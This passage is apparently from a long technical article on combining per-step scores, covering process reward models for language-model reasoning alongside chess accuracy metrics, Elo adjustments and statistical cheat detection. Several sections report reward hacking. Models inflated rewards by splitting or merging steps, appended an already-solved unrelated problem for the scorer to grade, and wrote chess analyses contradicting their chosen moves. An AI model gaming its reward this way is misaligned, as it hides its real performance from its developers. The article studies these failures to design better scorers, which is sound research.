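| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | B, A, C |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.27 | A, B, C |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | C, B, A |

The right order depends on what the scores mean. If they are accurate probabilities that each step is correct, their product is the chance that the whole chain is free of errors, and chain A should rank first. But if the 0.30 in chain C marks a mistake that the model corrected two lines later, the last score may be the fairer verdict.

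The product gives long chains low scores, which is reasonable if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose someone splits each step of chain A into four smaller ones. The chain is no more likely to contain an error, so each small step must be right about 97.4% of the time, and the product is still 0.59. The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all rise from 0.90 to 0.974, although the reasoning is the same. The product is misleading when a scorer gives every routine step about the same score, regardless of its size. An AIME chain of average length has 154 steps, and if each scores 0.99, the product is only 0.21.

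Using the minimum step score also penalises longer chains if the scorer makes mistakes. If it wrongly gives 1% of sound steps a low score, the chance that a flawless chain gets at least one low score is 10% for 10 steps and 79% for 154 steps.

Four of the six rules belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p equals the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches negative infinity. A lower p gives the worst steps more influence, so choosing among these four rules means deciding how much good steps should make up for a bad one.

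### How Lichess scores a game

Lichess begins with the accuracy of each move, which falls from 100 as the move costs more Win%. A plain average of these scores would be simplest, but Lichess warns that it can mislead when one side dominates completely or when a player makes a single blunder in a level game. Its own formula has four steps:

1. Divide the game into sliding windows of consecutive moves, with a window size that depends on the length of the game.
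2. Calculate the standard deviation of Win% within each window. This is the window's volatility, which is low in quiet phases and high in wild ones.
3. Average the move accuracies, using the volatilities as weights.
4. Calculate the harmonic mean of the move accuracies, and take the midpoint between it and the weighted average.

Suppose a player makes ten moves. Eight come in a quiet phase, each with an accuracy of 98 and a weight of 1. The other two come in a sharp phase, each with a weight of 10. One has an accuracy of 90, and the other is a blunder that drops 300 centipawns from a level position, for an accuracy of 31. The plain average is 90.5. The weighted average is 71.2 and the harmonic mean is 80.0, so the game accuracy, which is the average of those two, is 75.6.

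Lichess says it tuned this formula to match what players feel their accuracy should be. It had little else to tune the formula to, since a game's result isn't enough to determine whether the game should score 75.6 or 90.5.

Volatility weighting is meant to emphasize the important phases of a game, but Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* points out that a mistake also increases its own weight by making its window more volatile. The harmonic mean then gives low scores even more influence. Since the windows contain both players' moves, an opponent's blunder should also add weight to the player's moves around it.

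### What a drawn ending does to the score

The same blog proposes a measure with a more direct meaning. It averages the expected score a player lost per move, then compares that average with the averages from classical games between players rated at least 2500. A score of 80 means the game was more accurate than 80% of those games.

One of its test games is Blübaum–Sindarov from the 2026 Candidates tournament. Sindarov, playing Black, built up a winning advantage over several moves and lost it in one. The players then drew after a long, level ending. Chess Engine Lab removed every move from move 33 onwards and calculated the scores again:

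| Player | Lichess, full game | Lichess, ending removed | Percentile, full game | Percentile, ending removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blübaum (White) | 95.5 | 92.8 | 69.7 | 21.7 |
| Sindarov (Black) | 94.3 | 90.6 | 73.2 | 26.7 |

The players lose almost nothing on the moves in the ending, so including those moves spreads the earlier losses over many more moves. This lowers the average loss, and the game moves past nearly half the games in the comparison group. The Lichess score changes much less, partly because quiet moves have little weight. But its scale also squeezes strong games into a narrow range near the top, so a change of 2.7 points there isn't directly comparable with a change of 48 percentiles.

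Chess Engine Lab has no good way to keep easy moves from skewing the combined score. Leaving out level positions would also remove many complicated ones that the engine evaluates at 0.00. The blog favors weighting moves by the complexity of the position, but this would need a measure of difficulty like those Regan and others have tried to build. Reasoning chains have the same problem when a model adds routine arithmetic or restates its result.

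The choice of average can change which player gets the better score. Chess Engine Lab averages losses instead of scores, so in its version a higher p penalizes large mistakes more. With p at 0.8 or 1, Sindarov scores slightly better. With p at 1.2, Blübaum does, because he lost ground gradually while Sindarov gave up his advantage in one move. With p at 1, the players of a drawn game should get the same score, since both gave away the same amount. The small gap between them comes from fluctuations in the engine's evaluations.

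### Why chances of success should not be multiplied

A chess site's move scores all measure the same thing, but some process reward models score correctness and others score value. Zhang and colleagues argue that the aggregation rule has to suit the kind of score. The product and the minimum make sense for probabilities of correctness. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels estimate future success, and each estimate already covers the rest of the solution, so multiplying them counts the same risks repeatedly.

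In the algebra solution from earlier, the values after the four steps were 0.40, 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00. Their product is 0.15 and their minimum is 0.40, yet the finished solution has the right answer. Both numbers are low because the modest solver had trouble with the problem before the key idea appeared. The last score, 1.00, correctly describes the finished solution's chance of success, but it doesn't reflect the false second step, so a developer who relies on it is grading outcomes again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the last score departs from the purpose of a process reward model.

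They report that using the last score worked significantly better for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the other two rules worked significantly better for scorers trained on human or model-judged labels. Their detailed results support only the finding for human and model-judged labels. The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer from eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over seven benchmarks.

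| Scorer | Training labels | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 7B | Human | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' final 7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judging model | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
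| Zhang and colleagues' final 72B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judging model | 68.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |

Using the last step's score as the verdict was the worst rule for the three scorers with human or filtered labels. Among the four with plain Monte Carlo labels, it was the best rule for only one, and for none when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. The mathematical argument still holds for accurate estimates of success, but these scorers may not produce such estimates, especially if they were trained on hard labels, which resemble judgements of correctness.

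#### How the labels change the scorer

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of labels, Monte Carlo labels produced the best scorer for choosing answers and the worst for finding errors, partly because best-of-N selection checks only the final answer. A scorer isn't penalized for overlooking a false step in a solution with the right answer, and it may do worse if it notices the step and rejects the solution.

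To see how common this tolerance is, the team examined the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step. About half of them come from Omni-MATH, the harder olympiad-level set. On those, the Qwen scorer trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of cases, the one trained on human labels in 28.2%, and the team's final 7B scorer in 56.0%. When people checked the Qwen model's own answers, they found that flawed solutions with right answers became more common as problems got harder.

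The scores also show a drift towards grading outcomes. In four publicly available scorers, a solution's lowest score fell on its final step more than 40% of the time. When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest score largely determines the result, so these scorers often selected solutions by their final answer even though they scored every step.

Filtering the Monte Carlo labels with a judging model made the scorer better at finding errors. A scorer trained on the 40% of solutions that passed the filter found them about as well as one trained on the judging model's labels for the whole set. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between right and wrong, because many fully correct steps get less than 1. Soft labels would also cause a problem under the product rule, because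 a scorer that learns to give sound steps 0.7 would give a solution with ten of them only 0.03.

The team also tried a simple mean, in which a language model marked every step right or wrong and the program chose the answer with the highest share of right steps. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B as judge, this method picked a right answer 65.3% of the time, versus 67.6% when the same judge compared whole answers in a knockout tournament. Comparing whole answers was better in three of the four tests, which used two judges and two answering models.

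### Which solution each rule selects

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) isolated the effect of the rule by keeping the candidate solutions and their scores fixed. An early version of QwQ-32B wrote 32 solutions per problem, with problems drawn from one grade-school and one competition mathematics benchmark. With a Qwen scorer, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions to 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems, but accuracy hardly changed. Both rules got 447 of the grade-school problems right, and on the competition problems the product got 372 and the geometric mean 369. In most disagreements, both selected solutions had the right answer.

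So the rule may matter little to someone who wants only the answer. It matters more if people will read the chosen solution or a developer will train another model on it.

Zheng's main test measures how each rule's combined score changes when someone deletes a step. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and someone deletes the 0.7 step without changing the other scores. The product rises 43%, from 0.454 to 0.648, and the geometric mean rises 5%, from 0.821 to 0.865. The product rises whenever the deleted step scored below 1, even if the argument depended on that step. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below the original geometric mean. The minimum rises only if the deleted step had the single lowest score, and the last score doesn't change unless the deleted step was the last.

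In practice, the scorer rescores the shortened solution and may give the remaining steps lower scores because a step is missing. Zheng therefore deleted a step from solutions, rescored them, returned them to the candidates, and recorded how often the selected solution changed. Across seven scorers and both benchmarks, selection by the product changed more often than selection by the geometric mean (by 9.6 percentage points), the minimum (10.1) or the last score (12.7). The product was less stable than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in 11.

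For the Qwen scorer, the effect was small. In the cleanest comparison, the selected grade-school solution changed in 12 of 397 cases with the product and 7 with the geometric mean. On the competition problems, it changed in 17 and 11 of 302 cases, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The scorers also seemed to detect some of the gaps, since deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one.

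A changed selection isn't always worse, because a solution may be better without a redundant sentence. People compared 200 pairs of solutions from cases where the rules selected different solutions after a deletion. Most raters preferred the solution selected by the geometric mean in 113 cases, preferred the one selected by the product in one, and had no preference in 84. But when nothing had been deleted, most raters had no preference in 374 of 420 cases. Zheng doesn't recommend the geometric mean as a universal rule, and the evidence wouldn't support that.

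The mean can also do well at selection. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the product, minimum, maximum and mean. The maximum did badly, since one excellent step can't repair an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. That is a reasonable principle for proofs, but their test checked only whether answers were right.

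Their results also show that taking the minimum doesn't protect against a weak scorer. A conventional scorer with one billion parameters picked a right answer to 43.6% of grade-school problems when it had 8 candidates, but only 29.5% when it had 128. More candidates increase the chance that one has the right answer, but also the chance that a wrong one gets high scores on every step.

One defence is to combine the step scores with a vote. *SCAN* takes the lowest step score in each solution and adds up these minimums for all solutions that give the same answer. Suppose three solutions answer 12 and have minimums of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while a fourth answers 15 and has a minimum of 0.9. Choosing the solution with the highest minimum gives 15, but the weighted vote gives 12, by 1.2 to 0.9. In *SCAN*'s tests, the voting methods did better than choosing by the minimum alone. However, the vote doesn't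 identify which solution has the soundest reasoning.

### When the combined score is a training target

When the combined score is the reward in reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit both the scorer and the rule that combines the step scores. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean and the minimum as combining rules in this setting.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and a medical process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct. Two versions of the training differed only in whether the reward was the mean or the minimum of these scores. A solution got no reward if a program couldn't extract an answer from it, because otherwise the model could get high scores for reasoning that never reached a conclusion.

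When the reward was the mean step score, it rose to nearly 1.0 during training, but accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. When the reward was the minimum step score, it levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Fan and colleagues attribute the mean's failure to dilution. For example, a solution with four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 has a mean of 0.76. Adding 15 easy steps at 0.98 raises the mean to 0.925 but leaves the minimum at 0.2.

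This is good evidence that the rule made the difference in that experiment, which used one scorer and one set of questions. A model could still learn to exploit the minimum, either by writing false steps that the scorer accepts or by putting its whole argument into a few large steps so that fewer of them can get a low score.

Rahman and colleagues saw models raise their reward by making steps very small or very large. When the reward included the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many steps, as described earlier. Under another version of the reward, models put the whole solution into a single step, which scored 1 out of 1. Models also added an unrelated problem that they had already solved to the end of their answer, and the scorer graded that problem instead. The reward reached 1.0 while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. No aggregation rule helps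 if the scorer grades the wrong text, so the researchers also had to restrict the format of the answers.

*Stop Summation* uses the minimum to assign credit within a chain. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the first gets credit for 2.6, and the model can increase that total by adding more high-scoring steps. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest score from that point on, so each of the first three steps gets 0.2. In its example from a real training run, this change reduced the probability of the first incorrect step the most. Training with the sum had produced the model mentioned earlier that kept thinking and never solved anything.

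Developers of agents often still sum or average step scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data-analysis agents, describes these as the typical choices. *SeekJudge* (2026), on computer-use agents, averages the scores so that an agent can't get a higher score just by taking more steps, but an agent could still raise its average with easy actions.

Rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer, have the same weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that under the usual weighted mean, an answer that misses a critical requirement can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. If the critical requirement has a weight of 4 and six easy ones have a weight of 1 each, an answer that meets only the easy ones still gets 0.6. One alternative is to group requirements so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every requirement in it.

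*PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among solutions, limits this kind of compensation by using separate score ranges for answers judged right and wrong. A model labels the steps and also judges the final answer. The total stays below 0.3 if the answer is judged wrong, however good the steps look, and starts at 0.5 and rises with the quality of the steps if it is judged right. Step scores can then decide between two answers that both seem right, but can't lift an apparently wrong answer above them. A mistake in judging the final answer therefore outweighs all the step scores.

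### DeepSeek's objections and what followed

Before releasing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the developers' three reasons. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained, which complicates the whole process.

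DeepSeek instead trained its first version, R1-Zero, with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with another learned scorer, which rated how helpful an answer was. The model learned to write answers that the scorer rated highly, but it got worse at complex reasoning tasks.

The result was influential because it showed that a strong reasoning model didn't need step scores. DeepSeek had abandoned step scores early in the project, however, so the result didn't show that they were useless. Within a few months, *Stop Summation* traced part of the problem to summing step scores, and the medical experiment later found a large difference between the mean and the minimum. "Inevitably" therefore seems too strong, but learned scorers remain exploitable, as the experiments with *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* showed.

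### Training language models on engine-graded chess

Chess avoids the first two of DeepSeek's objections. Every move is a clearly defined step, and an engine can judge it far better than the model being trained can. If poor step scores were the only obstacle, language models should learn chess well from an engine's grades.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) mentions a specialised chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, but it evaluates moves directly without writing out any reasoning.

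In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained general language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The models saw each position with its legal moves, wrote out their reasoning and chose a move. One version of the reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The other was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by a network trained on 15 billion Stockfish evaluations.

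The graded reward generally worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing from the all-or-nothing version. When a weak model almost never finds the best move, nearly all its attempts get the same zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. A graded reward still gives a decent move a higher score than a terrible one. But even with that reward, every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles, while models with a chess rating of 1800 solve 66.5%.

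The researchers then trained two of the models to imitate 1,000 reasoning chains by OpenAI's o3 before starting reinforcement learning. The models' chains became more thorough, but their results didn't improve, and one model got worse. Simple tests suggested why. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. When asked to pick the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, barely above chance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models knew too little about chess for reinforcement learning to build on, however good the grades were.

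*ChessArena* (2025) tested a reward based on a move's rank among the legal moves, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Rank doesn't reflect how much better one move is than another. If only one of 30 legal moves avoids checkmate, the second-ranked move loses the game but still gets more than 0.9. In a quiet position with 30 legal moves, the tenth-best move may be nearly as good as the best but gets only about 0.7. A reward based on the chance of winning avoids both problems.

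#### Grading the analysis as well as the move

Those rewards depended only on the move, not on the written analysis. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, graded both. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 analyses that a program had written from Stockfish's output. Each analysis discussed three candidate moves in a fixed format, stating for each move whether it captured a piece or gave check, the size of the advantage, the chance of winning and how play might continue. The fixed format let a simple program later find each claim in the models' own analyses and compare it with the rules of chess or with Stockfish.

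In the second stage, one version of each model earned rewards only for its move and for following the format, while another also earned them for accurate claims. The tests used new puzzle positions.

| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in stated chances of winning (0 to 1) | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
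| Qwen3-8B, reward for moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for moves and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, reward for moves | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, reward for moves and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

With a reward for the move alone, accuracy more than doubled but the analysis got worse. The Llama model ended up contradicting its analysis in more than two thirds of positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) shows an extreme case in which another chess model discusses moving its king or rooks and then moves a pawn. Rewarding the claims as well restored the quality of the analysis without reducing accuracy.

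The improvement in the last two columns is partly expected, because the training rewarded accurate claims of the same kind. As a broader test, three language models rated the analyses on a scale from 1 to 5. With accuracy held equal, analyses from the models trained on moves and claims averaged 3.42 and 3.27, compared with 2.58 and 2.27 for models rewarded only for moves. But the models rewarded only for moves had skipped the imitation stage, so some of the difference may come from the tidy format.

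About 54% is well above the plateau that Hwang and colleagues found. Models that skipped the stage of imitating Stockfish's analyses also found the best move in 51% and 54% of positions, so that stage doesn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues used newer models and more training puzzles. They also scored single positions, while a puzzle can require several correct moves in a row, so the results may not be comparable. Still, the plateau doesn't look like a fixed limit for models of this size.

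Kim and colleagues also had to combine the scores for the different kinds of claim. They used a weighted mean whose weights change during training:

weight of claim type k ∝ exp((1 − average recent score on k) / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the types of claim the model scores poorly on, and a minimum weight ensures that every type still counts. Suppose there are only two types, the model averages 0.95 on captures and 0.35 on winning chances, and T is 0.5. Captures would then get 23% of the weight and winning chances 77%. With equal weights, the model could keep getting most of its reward from easy claims about captures.

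The changing weights helped only a little when the model had first been trained to imitate 10,000 analyses. After training on a million, the average error in stated winning chances was 18.7 percentage points with changing weights, compared with 22.0 with fixed weights. Changing the weights is a compromise between the mean and the minimum because it focuses on the model's weakest skill but still lets accurate claims make up for a false one within a single analysis.

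## How many scored steps a reliable judgement needs

The average scores of two players or two models will almost always differ a little, even if the two are equally good. Part of the difference is random error, as when one player guesses right in a few unclear positions. Another part may be bias, which is error in a consistent direction, such as an engine's tendency to score attacking moves too low. Scoring more moves reduces random error but not bias.

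### Telling two strong players apart

In Regan and Haworth's data, players rated 2700 lost an average of 0.056 per move on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a rival loses 0.064. By Regan's conversion formula, that gap of 0.008 is worth about 120 rating points. Most moves lose nothing and a few lose a lot, so assume that the losses on single moves have a standard deviation of 0.2. With n moves per player, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) is

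standard error = 0.2 × √(2/n)

Analysts commonly want a difference of at least two standard errors. Here that takes 5,000 moves per player.

This calculation treats every move as separate evidence, but moves from one game share an opponent, an opening and the player's form that day. If each game supplies m moves, and the losses on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of moves grows by a factor called the design effect:

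design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 moves per game and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. Each player then needs 12,250 moves, or about 400 games, which is eight years of play for a professional who plays 50 games a year. Even with that many games, the measured gap would still be smaller than two standard errors half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, we need about 800 games per player.

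Ignoring this correlation can make weak evidence look overwhelming. The University at Buffalo class notes *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) show a curve that predicts game results almost perfectly from engine evaluations of over 100,000 positions. The fit counts positions from the same game separately even though they share a result, which the notes call a statistical "swiz". If each game supplied 60 positions, the curve would be based on fewer than 1,700 results.

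The standard deviation and correlation above are assumptions. Regan's published 95% margins are somewhat narrower:

| Sample | Moves | Estimated rating | Margin | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest tournaments up to January 2012, pooled | 51,962 | 2742 | ±15 | ±21 |
| Players rated 2700, 2006–2009 | 7,032 | 2690 | ±41 | ±58 |
| Capablanca in his 1927 title match | 1,034 | 2730 | ±104 | ±146 |
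| Paul Morphy in part of an 1858 match | 165 | 2582 | ±323 | ±453 |

The last column includes the factor of 1.4 by which Regan widens his margins. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of moves, so this widening has the same effect as discarding half the moves. Morphy's 165 moves are compatible with any strength from below master level to far above what any human has reached.

Game results would separate the two players in fewer games. Against evenly matched opposition, a gap of 120 points changes the expected score by about 17 percentage points per game. If single results have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, 46 games per player are enough. Regan's narrower margins make the comparison closer, but results still give a more precise rating. After his correction, the moves from 50 games give a rating to within about 120 points, while the results give one to within about 80 if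 the opponents' ratings are known. A single move is such weak evidence of overall strength that having 30 times as many moves as results doesn't make up for it. Moves are more useful where results are missing or uninformative, or where someone wants to know which decisions went wrong.

Bias is harder to spot because these margins don't reveal it. Suppose the engine's bias toward quiet play adds 0.010 to the better player's measured average loss, raising it to 0.066 and putting that player second. With 5,000 moves each, the false gap is only half a standard error, too small to take seriously. With 80,000 moves each, it reaches two standard errors, and the wrong order looks well established. Guid and colleagues drew random samples of the champions' games, but this would not have exposed such an error.

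### Adding moves to Elo ratings

Zhou and colleagues tested whether Elo ratings can respond faster if they take move quality into account. Their system compares each centipawn loss with the average for the player's rating and adds up the evidence during the game. When the total reaches an upper or lower limit, the system treats the player as underrated or overrated and adjusts the rating slightly. The adjustment fades over later games.

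The data came from about 10 million Lichess games, and the analysis covered players with at least 100 rated games at slower time controls. When a player's rating was rising or falling, the new system reached each new level 0.28 games earlier than ordinary Elo on average, with a median of 0.20. Its corrections were in the right direction 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Large corrections were more reliable than small ones. The correlation between a correction and the player's later rating change was close to zero for the next game and about 0.03 over longer periods.

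So the system estimates skill with fewer games, but it saves only about a quarter of a game. The test may understate what moves can add. It used a smoothed Elo rating as the player's true trend, so anything the system detected that results never confirmed could not improve its score. Players with 100 games also already have fairly settled ratings, and newcomers would probably benefit more. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues assume that moves are independent when they argue that their method reaches decisions as quickly as possible.

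### Moves that are too good for the rating

In cheating cases, a statistical mistake can cost an honest player a career. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, explains how he tests whether someone's moves are too good for their rating. His model of fallible players gives the probability of every legal move in each position. He compares this to a die with 1,000 faces, on which each move occupies a number of faces in proportion to its probability. Rolling the die for every position shows how often an honest player of that rating would match the engine, and how much the number would vary by chance. The test result is a z-score:

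z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

Regan calculates one z-score for matches with the engine's first choice, another that also counts equally good moves as matches, and a third for the average scaled loss.

Suppose a player rated 2400 matches the engine on 170 of 270 moves. The model predicts 52.3%, or about 141 matches, with a standard deviation of roughly 8.2. The z-score is 3.5, which an honest player would reach about once in 4,500 samples. Regan also corrects for the dependence between moves. If the correction were the same factor of 1.4 as for his ratings, the z-score would fall to 2.5, which an honest player would reach about once in 160 samples.

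The expected number of matches depends on the player's official rating, which may be out of date. Regan mentions ratings that lagged behind players' true strength after the pandemic. If our player had improved to a true strength of 2700, the correct expected number would be about ten higher over 270 moves, so honest play would produce an average z-score of 1.3. With four times as many moves, the average would rise to 2.6, so the extra data would make an innocent player look guiltier.

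The positions matter as much as the player's rating. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* (Haworth, Biswas and Regan, 2015) lists games with suspiciously perfect play from before strong engines existed. In 1889, Max Weiss chose a move as good as the engine's on all 26 moves analysed, and Walter Browne did so on all 23 against Jan Timman in 1980. Their positions were unusually forcing, so the best move was easy to find. Matching on all 23 moves gives a z-score of 4.3 if an honest player would find the best move 55% of the time, but only 0.5 if the rate is 99%. Regan's full analysis put Browne's z-score below 0.50.

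In 2014, FIDE, the world chess federation, approved guidelines that required a z-score of at least 2.75 before statistics could support a finding of cheating. About one honest player in 340 would reach that score by chance, or about 15 in 5,000, so reaching it is not enough to show cheating without other evidence.

### Base rates and the number of players screened

An honest player reaches a z-score of 3.54 about once in 5,000 tests. The odds that a player with this score cheated are lower than 5,000 to 1, because most players are honest. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online. The table shows his estimates applied to 100,000 players, assuming that half of the cheats reach 3.54.

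| Setting | Cheats | Cheats above 3.54 | Honest players above 3.54 | Share of those above 3.54 who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person, 1 in 10,000 cheat | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| In person, 1 in 5,000 cheat | 20 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Online, 1 in 200 cheat | 500 | 250 | 20 | 93% |
| Online, 1 in 50 cheat | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

The same score is therefore strong evidence online and weak evidence in a tournament hall, unless something else already points to the player.

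Regan also asks how many people were playing that day, week or year, since someone will always have the highest score. Among 5,000 honest players, the chance that at least one reaches 3.54 is 63%. To keep the chance of any false alarm among them to 5%, an investigator would need a threshold of about 4.3. This allowance is unnecessary if an arbiter found a phone on a player before anyone had analysed the games, because the statistics didn't single out the suspect.

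All these odds depend on the model's standard deviation being correct. If the true figure were 20% larger, a score of 3.54 would be 2.95, which honest players reach about eight times as often. Regan checks this with large sets of games by presumably honest players, whose z-scores follow the expected bell curve. He also uses a test that the statistician David Spiegelhalter designed for medical predictions.

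Frederic Friedel told Regan in 2007 that chess officials want to "push a button, and get a number". Regan deliberately built his system differently. An automatic stage screens whole tournaments for players who deserve a closer look, but he doesn't use it for verdicts, and someone has to run the full test by hand.

### Disputes over engine agreement

Regan entered the field because of such a dispute. During the 2006 world championship match between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov, Topalov's manager Silvio Danailov accused Kramnik of using the engine Fritz 9. Regan started by trying to reproduce the evidence for the accusation, and found that the number of moves that agree with the engine depends on how the analyst defines agreement. An engine often changes its preferred move as it searches deeper. Suppose it prefers three moves in turn, which an honest player would choose 50%, 20% and 10% of the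 time. An analyst who accepts agreement at any depth will find 80% agreement, while a stricter analyst will find 50%.

In a newer example, Javokhir Sindarov reportedly matched Stockfish 18 on every move of his round-five win at the 2026 Candidates tournament. Regan got the same result with Stockfish and with another engine, Reckless. He made no accusation, and he had not yet fully calibrated his model for either engine. Even with full calibration, one perfect game is weak evidence of cheating when people noticed it because every move matched.

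Selecting moves can mislead even more than selecting games. Regan analysed 10,913 positions from the under-8 sections of the 2024 world cadet championships and estimated the children's strength at 1525 ± 45, close to their average rating of 1596. On the 632 moves they played within ten seconds, the estimate was 2860 ± 245, comparable to the rating of the best player in the world. On the 729 moves that took them five to ten minutes, it was 650 ± 235. Children move quickly when the choice is obvious and think longer when they are in trouble. Someone who looked only at the quick moves could accuse almost any child of cheating, and a larger sample of quick moves would only make the case look stronger.

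### Steps in one chain are not separate samples

Steps in a reasoning chain are at least as dependent as moves in a game, because they concern the same problem and one misreading can spoil everything after it. With a correlation of 0.05, a chain of 154 steps gives about as much information as 18 independent steps. The true correlation may be much higher. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark of agents, 63% of the steps in failed web-research attempts were wrong, compared with 12% in successful ones. That difference alone implies a correlation of roughly 0.16 between steps of the same attempt, although part of the difference comes from the benchmark's error-propagation rule.

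Repeated attempts at the same problem are also correlated. The AIME chains described earlier contained 295,453 steps but came from only 30 problems. If steps on the same problem had a correlation of just 0.01, they would be equivalent to fewer than 3,000 independent steps, and more attempts at those 30 problems could not raise the figure above 3,000. Researchers need more problems to support a claim about mathematical reasoning in general. When two models attempt the same problems, researchers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each problem, which removes much of the variation in difficulty.

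### How far people agree on a step

More steps don't help if the labels are unreliable. Some of the 89.1% agreement between Fan and colleagues' annotators would have occurred even with random labelling. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement, using the same formula as the error consistency of two models. The annotators' kappa was 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators could also see official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have steered them towards the same answers. A separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mainly made the work easier, but a moderate influence on the annotators would produce the same drop in agreement.

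The 84% also helps to interpret the judges' scores. The best judge's 81.6% is only a little lower, and a judge that scored 90% might have learned the original annotators' habits rather than become better at recognising mistakes.

Random labelling errors make differences between judges look smaller. If 10% of right-or-wrong labels are incorrect, judges with true accuracies of 90% and 80% appear to score 82% and 74%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about one and a half times as much data.

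*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found lower agreement on statements about chess. Language models explained moves, the explanations were split into single claims, and GPT-5.4 checked each claim with an engine and other chess tools. Four experienced players then judged 50 claims. Pairs of players agreed on 73% to 91% of them, but the kappa for the whole group was only 0.285. Kappa can be this low despite high agreement because the sample deliberately contained mostly claims that GPT-5.4 had marked as false. If two people each reject 85% of claims, they agree by chance 74.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of only 0.29.

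### Labels near a threshold

Disagreement is most likely near the line between two labels. Hebbar and colleagues also tested whether the explanations correctly called a move good or bad. Following Lichess, they labelled a move good if it lost up to 10 points of Win%, an inaccuracy if it lost 10 to 20, a mistake if it lost 20 to 30 and a blunder if it lost more than 30. They dropped the inaccuracies, 60 of the 325 positions. People often disagree with the engine about such moves, sometimes for good practical reasons. Including them would have tested whether a model agreed with a cutoff instead of whether it could recognise a bad move.

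Suppose the engine's estimate of a move's loss has a random error of about 2 points. With a single cutoff at 10, a move that really loses 11 points would count as good 31% of the time. If moves with estimated losses between 10 and 20 are removed, only an error of more than 10 points can give a move the opposite label. However, removing them also makes the test easier, and the results apply only to clear cases. Of the 60 dropped positions, 59 came from a set that the researchers designed to contain difficult decisions.

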